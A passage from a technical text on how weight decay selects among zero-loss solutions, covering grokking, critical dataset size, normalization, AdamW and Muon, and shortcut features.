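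Weight decay can remove the less efficient circuit or only shrink it, depending on how scores grow with the parameters. Suppose the two circuits must together produce a score of 1. The general circuit alone would need a norm of 1 to do this, and the memorizing circuit alone would need a norm of 2. If scores are proportional to the parameters, the combination with the smallest norm takes 0.8 of the score from the general circuit and 0.2 from the memorizing one. Its squared norm is 0.8, compared with 1 for the general circuit alone. If scores grow as the square of the parameters, as in a two-layer ReLU network, any contribution from the memorizing circuit increases the total squared norm, so the solution with the smallest norm drops that circuit completely. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes can occur in their simulation.

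### The critical dataset size

So far the theory assumes that the general rule is more efficient. To see why it would be, suppose we add one example to a training set that a network already fits. If the network gets the new example wrong, it has to change, which generally takes additional norm. A generalizing circuit gets every new example right, so its norm doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, whereas a memorizing circuit gets nearly every new example wrong and needs more norm as the dataset grows.

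Memorizing a handful of examples should take less norm than building the rotation circuit. Varma and colleagues therefore expect a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. As an invented example, suppose that achieving a certain lead takes a squared norm of 300 with the rotation circuit and 0.2 per example with memorization. The critical size is then 1,500 examples. Below it, weight decay favors memorization, and grokking should not happen however long training lasts.

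The penalties cross at 1,500 examples whatever the strength of decay, λ, because each penalty is λ/2 times the circuit's squared norm, and doubling λ doubles both. But a different λ can change how large the scores are at the end of training, so this prediction strictly holds only if the same circuit has the smaller penalty at every score. It also applies only to training that has converged, because weaker decay takes longer to replace one circuit with the other.

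### The tests of 2023

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer transformers, mostly on addition modulo 113. They first measured the efficiency of each circuit separately. They isolated memorization by giving the training pairs random labels, which left no rule to learn. They isolated the general rule by training on large parts of the table and checking that more than 95% of the norm of the output scores came from the wave pattern. They varied the dataset size, the strength of weight decay and the random seed.

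The memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach a given score when they had more examples to store. The norm of the generalizing networks did not depend on dataset size. Both results agree with the theory, but the differences between seeds were large, and in extreme cases a memorizing network was more efficient than a generalizing one.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network that had grokked could lose its ability to generalize, which they call ungrokking. To test this, they trained networks on the full table until the networks had learned it perfectly, then continued training on a small part of it. The general rule still fits the remaining examples, so abandoning it would barely lower the training loss. Yet when the remaining part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Final test accuracy dropped sharply below a certain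 dataset size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. Nine other tasks gave similar results, although in a few of them this size varied with the decay.

Networks often forget old material when they train on new material, but in these experiments the researchers only removed examples, so nothing in the data contradicted the rule. Ungrokking is therefore good evidence that training selects one zero-loss solution over another on grounds other than fit. Like misgrokking in diagonal networks, it also shows that the selected solution can be the worse one.

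Near the critical size, the theory allows for a third outcome, semi-grokking, in which both circuits remain and test accuracy rises late but only partway. To look for it, Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended with intermediate accuracy, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of steps before generalizing fully. One network with 1,532 training pairs reached a test accuracy of about 55% after 8 million steps, stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100% just as its parameter norm dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the general circuit, and that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalized fully with more time. Semi-grokking may therefore not be a lasting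 balance between the two circuits.

The critical dataset size also depends on the starting weights. Networks that had first learned the whole table kept a test accuracy of about 70% when trained further on only 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach that accuracy. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept". The starting weights would be expected to matter if training often stops, or nearly stops, before it reaches the minimum-norm solution.

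### What later work found about the threshold

Several later works accept this account. One of them, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, credits it with predicting ungrokking and semi-grokking before anyone had observed them. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reproduced semi-grokking and found that the threshold depends on the size of the network. A model with a hidden size of 64 needed about 3,000 examples of modular addition, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000 to reach similar accuracy. The threshold is less distinct on language data. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports that cutting a set of Yelp reviews to a tenth of its size lowered performance by only about 5%.

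Many studies use "critical size" in a more practical sense, to mean the amount of data below which networks don't grok within a fixed training time. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), none of 16 networks grokked with 25% of the table for addition modulo 113, or about 3,200 pairs. Yet some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalized from about half as many pairs after millions of steps. The time to grok rises extremely steeply as the dataset shrinks, and the efficiency theory doesn't explain why. A failure to grok in a short run therefore doesn't show that memorization is the more efficient solution.

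*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the central claim about efficiency for large tables. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and is trained on a random, fixed share of the table for addition modulo q. The result covers every solution with the smallest parameter norm among those with a margin of at least 1 on the training pairs. As q grows, the probability that all of these solutions are right on nearly all the remaining pairs approaches 1, however small the fixed share is.

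In their proof, Gu and colleagues first build a rotation circuit with about log q frequencies, whose squared parameter norm grows roughly as q^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. They then show that networks of low norm can produce relatively few patterns of errors. A randomly chosen training set is very likely to contain some errors from every widespread pattern, so networks with those patterns cannot fit it. Their bounds imply that a network that fits the training pairs but fails on a fixed fraction of the others needs a squared norm of at least roughly q^(5/6). For large enough q, this is more than the rotation circuit needs, so the minimum-norm solutions must generalize.

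The two growth rates differ by a factor of only q^(1/6), which is 2.2 at q = 113, so unknown constants could easily outweigh it at the sizes used in experiments. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training reaches a minimum-norm solution. In training runs, the share of the table that networks needed fell from 33% at q = 47 to 20% at q = 211, while the number of examples rose from about 730 to 8,900.

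Gu and colleagues also show that the result depends on the task. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, as in a sudoku. Addition tables are Latin squares, but most Latin squares follow no simple rule. For a random one, no learning method can reliably fill in a fixed fraction of the missing entries as the table grows. In experiments with 97 symbols, 24 networks trained on irregular tables fitted their training entries but got less than 0.14% of the others right. Another 30 networks, trained on addition tables with scrambled symbol names, had a median test accuracy of 100%. Scrambling the names hides the rule from a person without changing the norm that the network needs.

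### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can grok without weight decay, as Power and colleagues found in 2022, so weight decay cannot be the only reason that training favors the efficient, generalizing circuit. Varma and colleagues name this as the biggest limitation of their theory. They suggest that another effect, such as the bias of gradient descent toward large margins, also favors this circuit, and that the speed of the switch depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. This would explain why weaker decay delays grokking without always preventing it. But the suggestion is of little use unless researchers can identify and measure the other effect.

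*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that rounding errors often stop grokking when there is no weight decay. The weights keep growing after the network has fitted its data, and eventually the right answer's score leads the others by so much that, when computing the loss, the computer adds a tiny number to 1 and gets exactly 1. With standard 32-bit numbers, this happens at a lead of about 17. The recorded loss on that example is then zero, and the part of its gradient that would raise the right answer's score disappears. In networks that had begun to generalize without decay, progress stopped when these errors set in. Computing the loss with 64-bit numbers postponed the errors and let test accuracy rise further.

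Prieto and colleagues made networks grok without weight decay by changing training in two ways. In one, they replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows only linearly, which they call StableMax. Networks with two hidden layers then learned addition modulo 113 from 40% of the table, while their parameter norm rose substantially. The other change was to remove from each gradient the part that points along the current weights, so that training could not simply scale the network up. Networks trained this way generalized with almost no delay, in one case within 400 steps.

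Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay helps mainly by preventing runaway scaling and the rounding errors it causes. This is an alternative to the idea that decay selects the general circuit directly, but the two explanations have much in common. An update at right angles to the weights leaves their norm almost unchanged if the step is small. With the norm fixed, the network can lower its loss only by becoming more efficient, meaning that it gets better scores from the same norm. The second change therefore removes weight decay but keeps the pressure toward efficiency, as does the clamping of the norm described earlier.

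The StableMax result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Scaling up a network raises its norm without making its circuits less efficient, so a rising norm alone is not evidence against the theory. The relevant quantity is the ratio of the margin to the norm. Gradient descent on cross-entropy is known to increase this ratio in homogeneous networks even after they have fitted the data, but the theorems that show this assume a loss that shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. The StableMax loss shrinks much more slowly, so measurements are needed to determine whether the ratio also drives grokking under StableMax.

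Squared loss is a different test because it doesn't reward ever larger scores. Boursier and colleagues knew of no case of grokking in regression without weight decay, but Prieto and colleagues cite several in one-hidden-layer networks trained on squared loss. Deeper networks did not generalize in the same settings.

### The distillation experiments

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, argue more strongly that weight decay and a falling norm are not essential to grokking. They use knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns partly from a trained teacher's output probabilities. Their teacher had grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113, and the student learned the same operation modulo 107. With the teacher's help, students generalized quickly from 20% of the modulo-107 table, even without weight decay, and their norm rose throughout training. Without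 the teacher, students trained on 20% of the table had still not generalized after 30,000 steps, with or without decay.

These results refute the claim that grokking requires a falling norm, but they are weaker evidence about which circuit is more efficient. A teacher's probabilities contain information that the correct answers alone do not, so students trained with and without a teacher face different constraints, and a solution that satisfies one set may not satisfy the other. Singh and colleagues also treat 25% of the table as the minimum needed for generalization, but the experiments of Varma and colleagues show that networks can generalize from less if they train for much longer.

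In the comparison without a teacher, with 30% of the table, only students that used weight decay grokked within 15,000 steps. With a teacher and 20% of the table, weight decay was not necessary but still improved the final result.

### Other penalties produce grokking too

Another objection is that regularization causes grokking but the L2 norm is not special. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a network on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97 with one of three penalties: the usual L2 norm, the L1 norm (which favors sparse weights), or the nuclear norm (which favors low-rank matrices). All three led to grokking, and weakening any of them lengthened the delay before generalization. With the L1 penalty, the network generalized even though the L2 norm of its parameters rose after memorization.

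They also proved that the two phases of training under weight decay occur with a wide class of penalties, provided the loss meets a condition near the starting point. The second phase again takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). If the zero-loss solution with the lowest penalty generalizes, the result is grokking.

Whether a weight penalty leads to a generalizing solution depends on how well the penalty matches the task. Notsawo and colleagues tried to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 random weighted sums. With an L1 penalty, a linear model fitted the sums quickly and recovered the true list much later. With an L2 penalty, large initial weights and weak decay, the error on new data also dropped suddenly after a delay but stayed high. Weight decay caused the drop by removing the null-space part of the weights, which has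 no effect on the 30 sums. The true list has a null-space part too, which weight decay also removes, so a longer run could not have helped.

The rotation circuit, by contrast, apparently does well under all three penalties, so we can't tell from final accuracy on modular addition alone which penalty is responsible. Modular addition is also an unusually favorable case for weight decay.

### How much of the explanation survives

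Weight decay is one of several ways to get a network to grok, and the absolute size of the parameters does not explain well why the network generalizes, since networks can also grok while their norm rises or stays fixed. Studies that track the norm can suggest otherwise, but the patterns they find describe only ordinary training with weight decay. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a noticeable delay, and the median ratio between the two was 0.42. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, five different setups grokked at nearly the same average weight size.

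The weight that a network keeps in flat directions, which the training data leave undetermined, matters for grokking. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares ordinary gradients with other learning rules, some of which send error signals back through fixed random connections. Several of these rules fitted the training data for modular addition but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 passes through the data. In nine setups with three runs each, the weight left in the flat directions at the end of training separated the networks that grokked from those that didn't, without overlap. A likely reason is that weight decay normally removes this leftover weight, whereas a learning signal that isn't the gradient of the loss can keep adding it back. This supports the view that weight decay makes a network drift along the zero-loss set, but the weight was compared at the end of training, so the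 result can't fully separate cause from effect.

The efficiency theory is well supported when weight decay is present, training is long, and the choice is between a compact rule and a growing list of exceptions. In language models, the choice is rarely that clear. Varma and colleagues expect these models to contain many families of circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. The switch from memorizing to generalizing would then be gradual. Efficiency is also harder to define for circuits that don't fit the training data perfectly.

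The argument from dataset size is also limited to circuits that fail on new examples, a restriction that is easy to miss in modular addition. If two general rules agree on every input of the kind used in training, more such data does not increase the weight norm either one needs, so the dataset's size cannot change which one weight decay favors.

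## Why normalization layers, AdamW and short training weaken the selection

The theory so far depends on three conditions that often hold in small experiments but often fail in large ones. First, shrinking the weights must change the network's function, or at least its scores. Second, weight decay must act like an L2 penalty. Third, training must reach zero loss, then continue long enough for weight decay to move the network along the zero-loss set. Normalization layers undermine the first condition, AdamW the second, and single-pass training on huge datasets the third.

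### Weights that can shrink without changing the function

A normalization layer rescales the numbers that reach it to a standard size. Batch normalization does this for each unit over a batch of examples, and layer normalization does it for each example over the units of a layer. Doubling the weights just before such a layer doubles the numbers that enter it, and the layer divides out the factor of two. The loss L is therefore scale-invariant in these weights w, meaning that L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c.

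For such weights, no minimum-norm solution exists, because any function they can compute is also available at a smaller norm. Van Laarhoven (2017) concluded in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that the L2 penalty does not simplify the function in this case. In the slow phase of the two-timescale theorem, the pull toward the origin lies entirely within the zero-loss set, so the weights shrink straight toward zero without changing the function.

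That argument assumes infinitely small steps. With steps of ordinary size, the norm matters because it determines how far each step turns the weights. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is always at right angles to w, and its size is inversely proportional to ‖w‖. Let g be the gradient's size when ‖w‖ = 1. With learning rate η, a step has length ηg/‖w‖ and turns the weights by an angle of about ηg/‖w‖². The factor η/‖w‖² is called the effective learning rate. Halving the norm makes each step turn the weights about four times as far.

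### How decay sets the effective learning rate

Decay shrinks the norm, and gradient steps increase it, because a step at right angles to w always leads farther from the origin. By Pythagoras, the squared norm after one step is

(1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²g²/‖w‖²

For small ηλ, decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² from the squared norm, and the gradient step adds η²g²/‖w‖². The two balance when

‖w‖⁴ = ηg²/(2λ)

At this norm, each step turns the weights by an angle of

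ηg/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ)

This expression does not depend on the size of the gradient. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) and *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) both give it. Van Laarhoven had already derived the equilibrium norm but wrote the effective learning rate as √(η/λ), apparently by mistake, since the formulas in that work imply √(ηλ).

With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and g = 1, the norm settles at 3.16 and each step turns the weights by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. Raising λ to 0.002 lowers the norm to 2.24 and doubles the angle. Quadrupling η instead would also double the angle. For these weights, λ is in effect a second control on the learning rate. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites Li and Arora's result that one can replace weight decay on scale-invariant weights with an exponentially growing learning rate.

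Van Laarhoven tested this on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, using a network with four convolutional layers and batch normalization. The best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ, as expected if only their product, ηλ, matters. When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to norm 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect on test error unless it was very large.

The equilibrium formula treats g as constant, but g changes as the network's fit improves or worsens. In *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026) exactly solved a simplified regression model with normalization and found that its balance point is unstable. With constant η and λ, the norm keeps moving away from that point and returning. The formula is therefore best read as an average for noisy training.

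Real networks also contain parameters that are not scale-invariant, such as those of the output layer. In an experiment in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), decay shrank two scale-invariant layers much more than the output layer. A low total norm in such a network may therefore reflect the learning rate and λ more than the simplicity of its function. This may also be why holding the norm fixed had little effect on grokking in the normalized transformer that Truong and colleagues tested.

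### A later drift toward flatter solutions

Weight decay can still influence which zero-loss solution a normalized network reaches, but through a different mechanism. In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) analyzed full-batch gradient descent with weight decay on a fully scale-invariant loss. Once the network fits its data, the gradient is small and barely offsets the decay, so the weight norm falls and the effective learning rate rises until the steps begin to overshoot.

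The one-dimensional loss (s/2)x², where s measures the sharpness of the valley, shows when this happens. Each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηs, so x grows in magnitude once η exceeds 2/s. For a network, Lyu, Li and Arora define sharpness as the largest curvature of the loss after rescaling the weights to norm 1. When the effective learning rate reaches about 2 divided by this sharpness, the weights start to oscillate across the valley. The oscillation also moves them along the zero-loss set, and the theorem shows that this movement gradually lowers the sharpness.

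In linear regression with batch normalization, the flattest solution is also the minimum-norm linear model. Any component of the weights in the null space of the data takes up part of the fixed norm without affecting the training outputs. The component that does affect them is then shorter, so a small rotation of the weights changes the normalized outputs more, which makes the minimum sharper. The flattest solution therefore has no null-space component, which is the same end point that Krogh and Hertz predicted for ordinary weight decay, although the mechanism is different. No general result connects the flattest solution to the smallest-norm solution in deep networks.

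Lyu, Li and Arora also observed the drift in experiments. A normalized image classifier fitted all its CIFAR-10 training images after about 680 steps. Over about 47,000 steps, its sharpness fell and its test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. After a period of instability, test accuracy reached 84.3%. Removing either normalization or weight decay eliminated the effect. The theorem requires small learning rates, a smooth set of minima and no sampling noise.

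### AdamW limits the largest weight

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less. AdamW leaves the penalty out of the loss and shrinks every weight by the same fraction ηλ at each step.

The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version that uses only the sign of each gradient:

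θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · sign(∇L)

The right-hand side equals (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλ · (−sign(∇L)/λ). Each step therefore moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way toward a corner of the box in which every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ. Weights inside the box stay there, and weights outside it shrink until they reach its boundary.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a corresponding result for AdamW itself. If AdamW uses all the data at every step and converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value. The result holds if the learning rate never increases, its sum over all steps is infinite, and β₁ ≤ β₂, where β₁ controls the averaging of past gradients and β₂ that of their squares.

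This theorem doesn't rank zero-loss solutions inside the box. At λ = 0.1, every zero-loss solution with all its weights between −10 and 10 meets the conditions, whatever its L2 norm. Any preference among these solutions has to come from the path of training.

The earlier training example, where the input (2, 1) should give 2, shows that such a preference can exist and differ from the L2 one. The zero-loss solutions satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 2.

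| Criterion | Weights | Squared L2 norm | Largest weight | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 norm | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Smallest largest weight | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Adam with a weak L2 penalty in the loss, if it converges, ends near (0.8, 0.4). With AdamW, the gradient of w₁ is always twice that of w₂, but Adam divides out this factor of two and changes both weights by the same amount, ignoring the tiny constant it adds to avoid dividing by zero. Only the decay affects the difference w₁ − w₂, shrinking it by a fraction ηλ at each step. AdamW therefore ends near (0.67, 0.67).

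That solution has a null-space part, which gradient descent with weight decay would remove. AdamW keeps it because dividing by gradient size turns the updates away from the direction of the training input. With several training examples, different weights can receive different updates, so AdamW need not find the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. On the example 1 + 1 = 2, the solution (1, 1) has both the smallest L2 norm and the smallest maximum weight, so we can't use that example to tell the optimizers apart.

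Xie and Li tested the bound on a small two-layer transformer trained to predict text. With λ = 1 and λ = 2, the largest weight approached 1/λ when the averaging constants met the theory's conditions, but exceeded it with the common defaults β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. They don't expect weights to reach the bound when gradients are very noisy, because the noise increases the number Adam divides by and shrinks the average step.

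### Muon limits the largest singular value

Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, replaces each update matrix with one whose singular values are all 1. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves that, with decoupled weight decay and suitably shrinking learning rates, Muon converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss while keeping each matrix's spectral norm, its largest singular value, at or below 1/λ. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) explains that each step moves the matrix partway toward an extreme point of the permitted set, just as AdamW moves toward a corner of its box.

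A tight limit of this kind can reverse the preference for low rank. In an earlier example, the training data fixed the two diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix at 1. An L2 penalty on a four-layer linear network favored a rank-one solution such as the matrix of ones, whose singular values are 2 and 0. Under Muon with λ = 1, no layer can have a singular value above 1, and neither can their product. This rules out the matrix of ones but permits the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1. At λ = 0.1, the limit is 10 per layer, which permits both matrices.

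Even a loose limit may matter for stability. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) note in *Muown* that without weight decay, the spectral norms of weight matrices drift upward during training with Muon.

### Cautious weight decay

*Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies decay to a weight only when the optimizer's own update doesn't push that weight away from zero. The paper proves that several common optimizers with this rule minimize the original loss without the distortion that a penalty or limit on the weights introduces. After reaching a set of minima, the network moves along it until no other nearby minimum has every weight at least as small in absolute value.

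This criterion is weaker than minimum norm. In the model trained on 1 + 1 = 2, it allows a move from (−1, 3) to (0, 2), because both weights shrink in magnitude. It does not favor continuing to (1, 1), because the first weight would have to grow, so the model would keep the doubling rule.

The cautious rule nevertheless worked better in practice. A language model with a billion parameters, trained with AdamW on 100 billion tokens, reached a validation loss of 2.70 without decay, 2.65 with ordinary decay and 2.56 with the cautious rule. In a similar-sized model, the cautious rule gave a lower loss than ordinary decay but a larger parameter norm, so a smaller final norm isn't a reliable sign of what decay contributes in such training.

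### Language models that see their data once

A language model that makes one pass through its training text never approaches zero loss, since text is partly unpredictable and every batch is new. Weight decay therefore has no large set of perfect fits to choose from. The data may still leave some parameters poorly determined, but training may end before decay removes them.

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps. The learning rate η peaked at 0.0006 and then fell to a tenth of that. With a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, the sum of ηλ over the run is about 1.65, so even a weight that the loss never affected would keep about 19% of its original size.

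Decay lowered the final training loss in these runs, which a penalty meant to prevent overfitting would not normally do. The gap between training and validation loss was near zero even without decay, so there was little overfitting to prevent. D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the benefit to a higher effective learning rate. AdamW's steps have roughly the same length whatever the size of the gradient, so the angle by which they turn the weights is proportional to η/‖w‖. Decay increases this angle by keeping ‖w‖ small. At first, the larger steps add noise and can make the loss higher than without decay. When the learning rate falls late in training, the noise fades and the faster progress results in a lower loss.

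To test this, they trained a model without decay but adjusted its learning rate so that η/‖w‖ matched that of a run with decay. The two loss curves coincided, which is strong evidence that decay affected the loss by changing the effective learning rate, at least at this scale.

The match required 32-bit numbers. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large-scale training, the runs without decay diverged. In another experiment with longer stretches of text and a learning rate of 0.001, bfloat16 training without decay diverged for every random seed, while decay kept it stable. So decay can be necessary for training to succeed without selecting among zero-loss solutions.

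### Repeated data and much stronger decay

The case for decay as a guard against overfitting returns when text is scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. At the usual λ = 0.1, too many passes raised the validation loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes for each size, larger models did better again. The best values were:

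| Parameters | Passes | Peak learning rate | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |

Tuning increased the total decay over training by a larger factor than it increased λ. For the 300-million-parameter model, the best run at λ = 0.1 used 8 passes and a peak learning rate of 0.001. With batches of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, ηλ adds up to about 0.3 over that run and about 31 over the tuned run. A weight affected only by decay would keep 73% of its size in the first run and shrink almost to zero in the second. Strong decay therefore gave these models something close to the long training that the slow phase requires.

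Other results link the need for strong decay to repetition. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the loss at every compute budget when models saw their data once, but reduced overfitting when they saw it repeatedly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that the best weight decay increased with repetition, up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. When Kim and colleagues added fresh text generated by a trained model to the repeated data, the best λ returned to 0.1.

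These results fit the view that decay discourages memorization, but they don't show that the models approach minimum-norm solutions, because the models were trained with AdamW and stronger decay also changes the effective learning rate. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that results on repeated data also depended substantially on the batch size and improved with a combination of changes that included applying decay to the embeddings.

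### Image classifiers pushed toward larger norms

Image classifiers usually pass through their data many times and fit it closely, so they are a better test of the minimum-norm account. An early challenge came from Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, who replaced the usual penalty with a multiple of

| ‖θ‖² − μ² |

This "norm-bias" penalty pulls the norm toward μ instead of zero, with μ set slightly above the norm reached by training with weight decay. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs.

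| Network | Batch normalization | No penalty | Weight decay | Norm-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | yes | 93.40% | 94.76% | 94.99% |
| DenseNet-40 | yes | 90.78% | 92.26% | 92.46% |
| MobileNetV2 | yes | 92.84% | 93.64% | 93.64% |
| ResNet-20 with Fixup | no | 10.00% | 91.42% | 91.55% |
| Four-layer network | no | 58.88% | 58.95% | 59.13% |

Goldblum and colleagues concluded that the benefits of weight decay are unlikely to come from small-norm solutions being better. Scale invariance weakens this conclusion for the three networks with batch normalization. Most of these networks' weights can grow without changing the function the network computes, so a larger target norm mainly lowers the effective learning rate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether simpler functions generalize better.

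The two networks without batch normalization provide a fairer test, but their gains are only 0.13 and 0.18 percentage points, with standard errors of up to 0.09 on each average. The network using Fixup, an initialization method that makes batch normalization unnecessary, had a mean final norm of 24.5 with weight decay and 31.6 with norm-bias, so a moderately larger norm did no visible harm. This doesn't refute the margin theory either, since a network's margin can grow along with its norm.

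A result from D'Angelo and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the minimum-norm account. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers with the same λ but different initial learning rates, then lowered the learning rate to the same small value in every run. The runs ended with the same training loss and parameter norm, and therefore the same penalized loss, but those with large initial learning rates had the lowest test errors.

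They suggest that decay stops cross-entropy from falling to zero, which keeps the random variation between batches large, and that this noise favors networks whose outputs respond less to small changes in the parameters. In their experiments, test error depended mainly on the product ηλ. They present the mechanism as a conjecture with experimental support, but the unequal test errors already show that the penalized loss alone didn't determine how well these networks generalized.

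### Where the minimum-norm account still holds

The account is most reliable for a network without normalization layers that trains by gradient descent with an L2 penalty, fits a small dataset exactly, and then keeps training for several multiples of 1/(ηλ) steps. Even then, training may stop at a KKT point that isn't the minimum-norm solution.

Weight decay can still select among solutions when some of these conditions fail. The transformers in the main grokking experiments of Truong and colleagues used AdamW, so the L2 theory describes them only approximately. But if one solution has small weights by several measures, as the rotation circuit for modular addition apparently does, different kinds of decay can favor it. Normalization also doesn't cancel the effect of decay on every part of a network. In many transformers, it comes before the query and key matrices but not after them, so shrinking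 these matrices changes the attention scores, and strong decay can still lower the rank of their product.

Fine-tuning often reaches near-zero loss but ends before weight decay has had time to select among solutions. A pretrained model may fit a small new dataset almost perfectly within a few passes. With a learning rate η of 0.00001, λ = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, ηλ adds up to only 0.001, so decay shrinks any weight by at most about 0.1%. The solution the model reaches therefore depends almost entirely on its pretrained weights and the updates from the new data.

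## Shortcuts and rules: what low-norm solutions do on out-of-distribution inputs

Suppose a network learns to recognize cows from photographs in which every cow stands on grass and no other animal does. The animal's shape is a core feature, which predicts the label both in training and elsewhere. The grass is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label only in training. We can find out which feature the network uses by testing it on a photograph of a cow on a beach, but not by testing it on held-out photographs from the same collection, because cows and grass still appear together in those.

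### A tie between two features

A linear model shows how weight decay settles such a tie. Let the label y be 1 or −1, let the core feature equal y, and let the shortcut equal B times y. If the weights on them are w_c and w_s, every zero-loss solution satisfies w_c + B·w_s = 1, and the one with the smallest norm is

(w_c, w_s) = (1, B)/(1 + B²)

With B = 3, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3. Reversing the shortcut gives an input of class 1 a core feature of 1 and a shortcut of −3. Its score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which puts it in the wrong class. If the core feature instead has size 3 and the shortcut size 1, the weights swap, and the input with the reversed shortcut scores 0.8, which puts it in the correct class.

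A larger feature needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the output. With B = 3, using the core feature alone requires a squared norm of 1, using the shortcut alone requires 0.11, and the best mixture requires 0.10. The calculation doesn't depend on which feature is the core one. Dividing the shortcut by 3 before training would give both features a weight of 0.5 and the reversed input a score of 0. Repeating a feature has the same effect as enlarging it, so a shortcut of size 1 that appears in nine input coordinates again gives a score of −0.8.

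Other training methods divide the weight differently. The table uses B = 3 and very weak decay, with the results for diagonal networks and AdamW taken from earlier sections.

| Method | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Score, shortcut reversed | Score, shortcut absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, gradient descent with decay | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Diagonal network, smallest norm | 0 | 0.33 | −1.00 | 0 |
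| Linear model, AdamW | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

All three get the reversed input wrong.

How much a deep network relies on a feature depends only partly on the feature's size in the raw input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a model can extract it. They generated data from two features, amplified one, and measured how much more a trained model relied on it than the best possible classifier would. When each feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less reliable. An image classifier showed the same bias toward the larger of two colored shapes.

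This bias grew with the number of layers and was small in linear models. This is consistent with the calculation above, which assumes that the two features always agree. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, the features sometimes disagree, so the examples determine a linear model's weights on them. The model can then offset an amplification of 64 with a weight 64 times smaller.

### Decay makes networks agree

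Without decay, the starting weights settle a tie, as they did between addition and doubling. In the model with B = 3, the loss gradient never changes the quantity 3w_c − w_s, and once the model fits its data, the score of the reversed input is

−0.8 + 0.6 · (3w_c − w_s)

If the starting weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, this score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.9, and about 34% of the models classify the reversed input correctly. After two decay periods, only about one model in a thousand still does. Decay has made nearly all the models give the same answer, which in this case is wrong.

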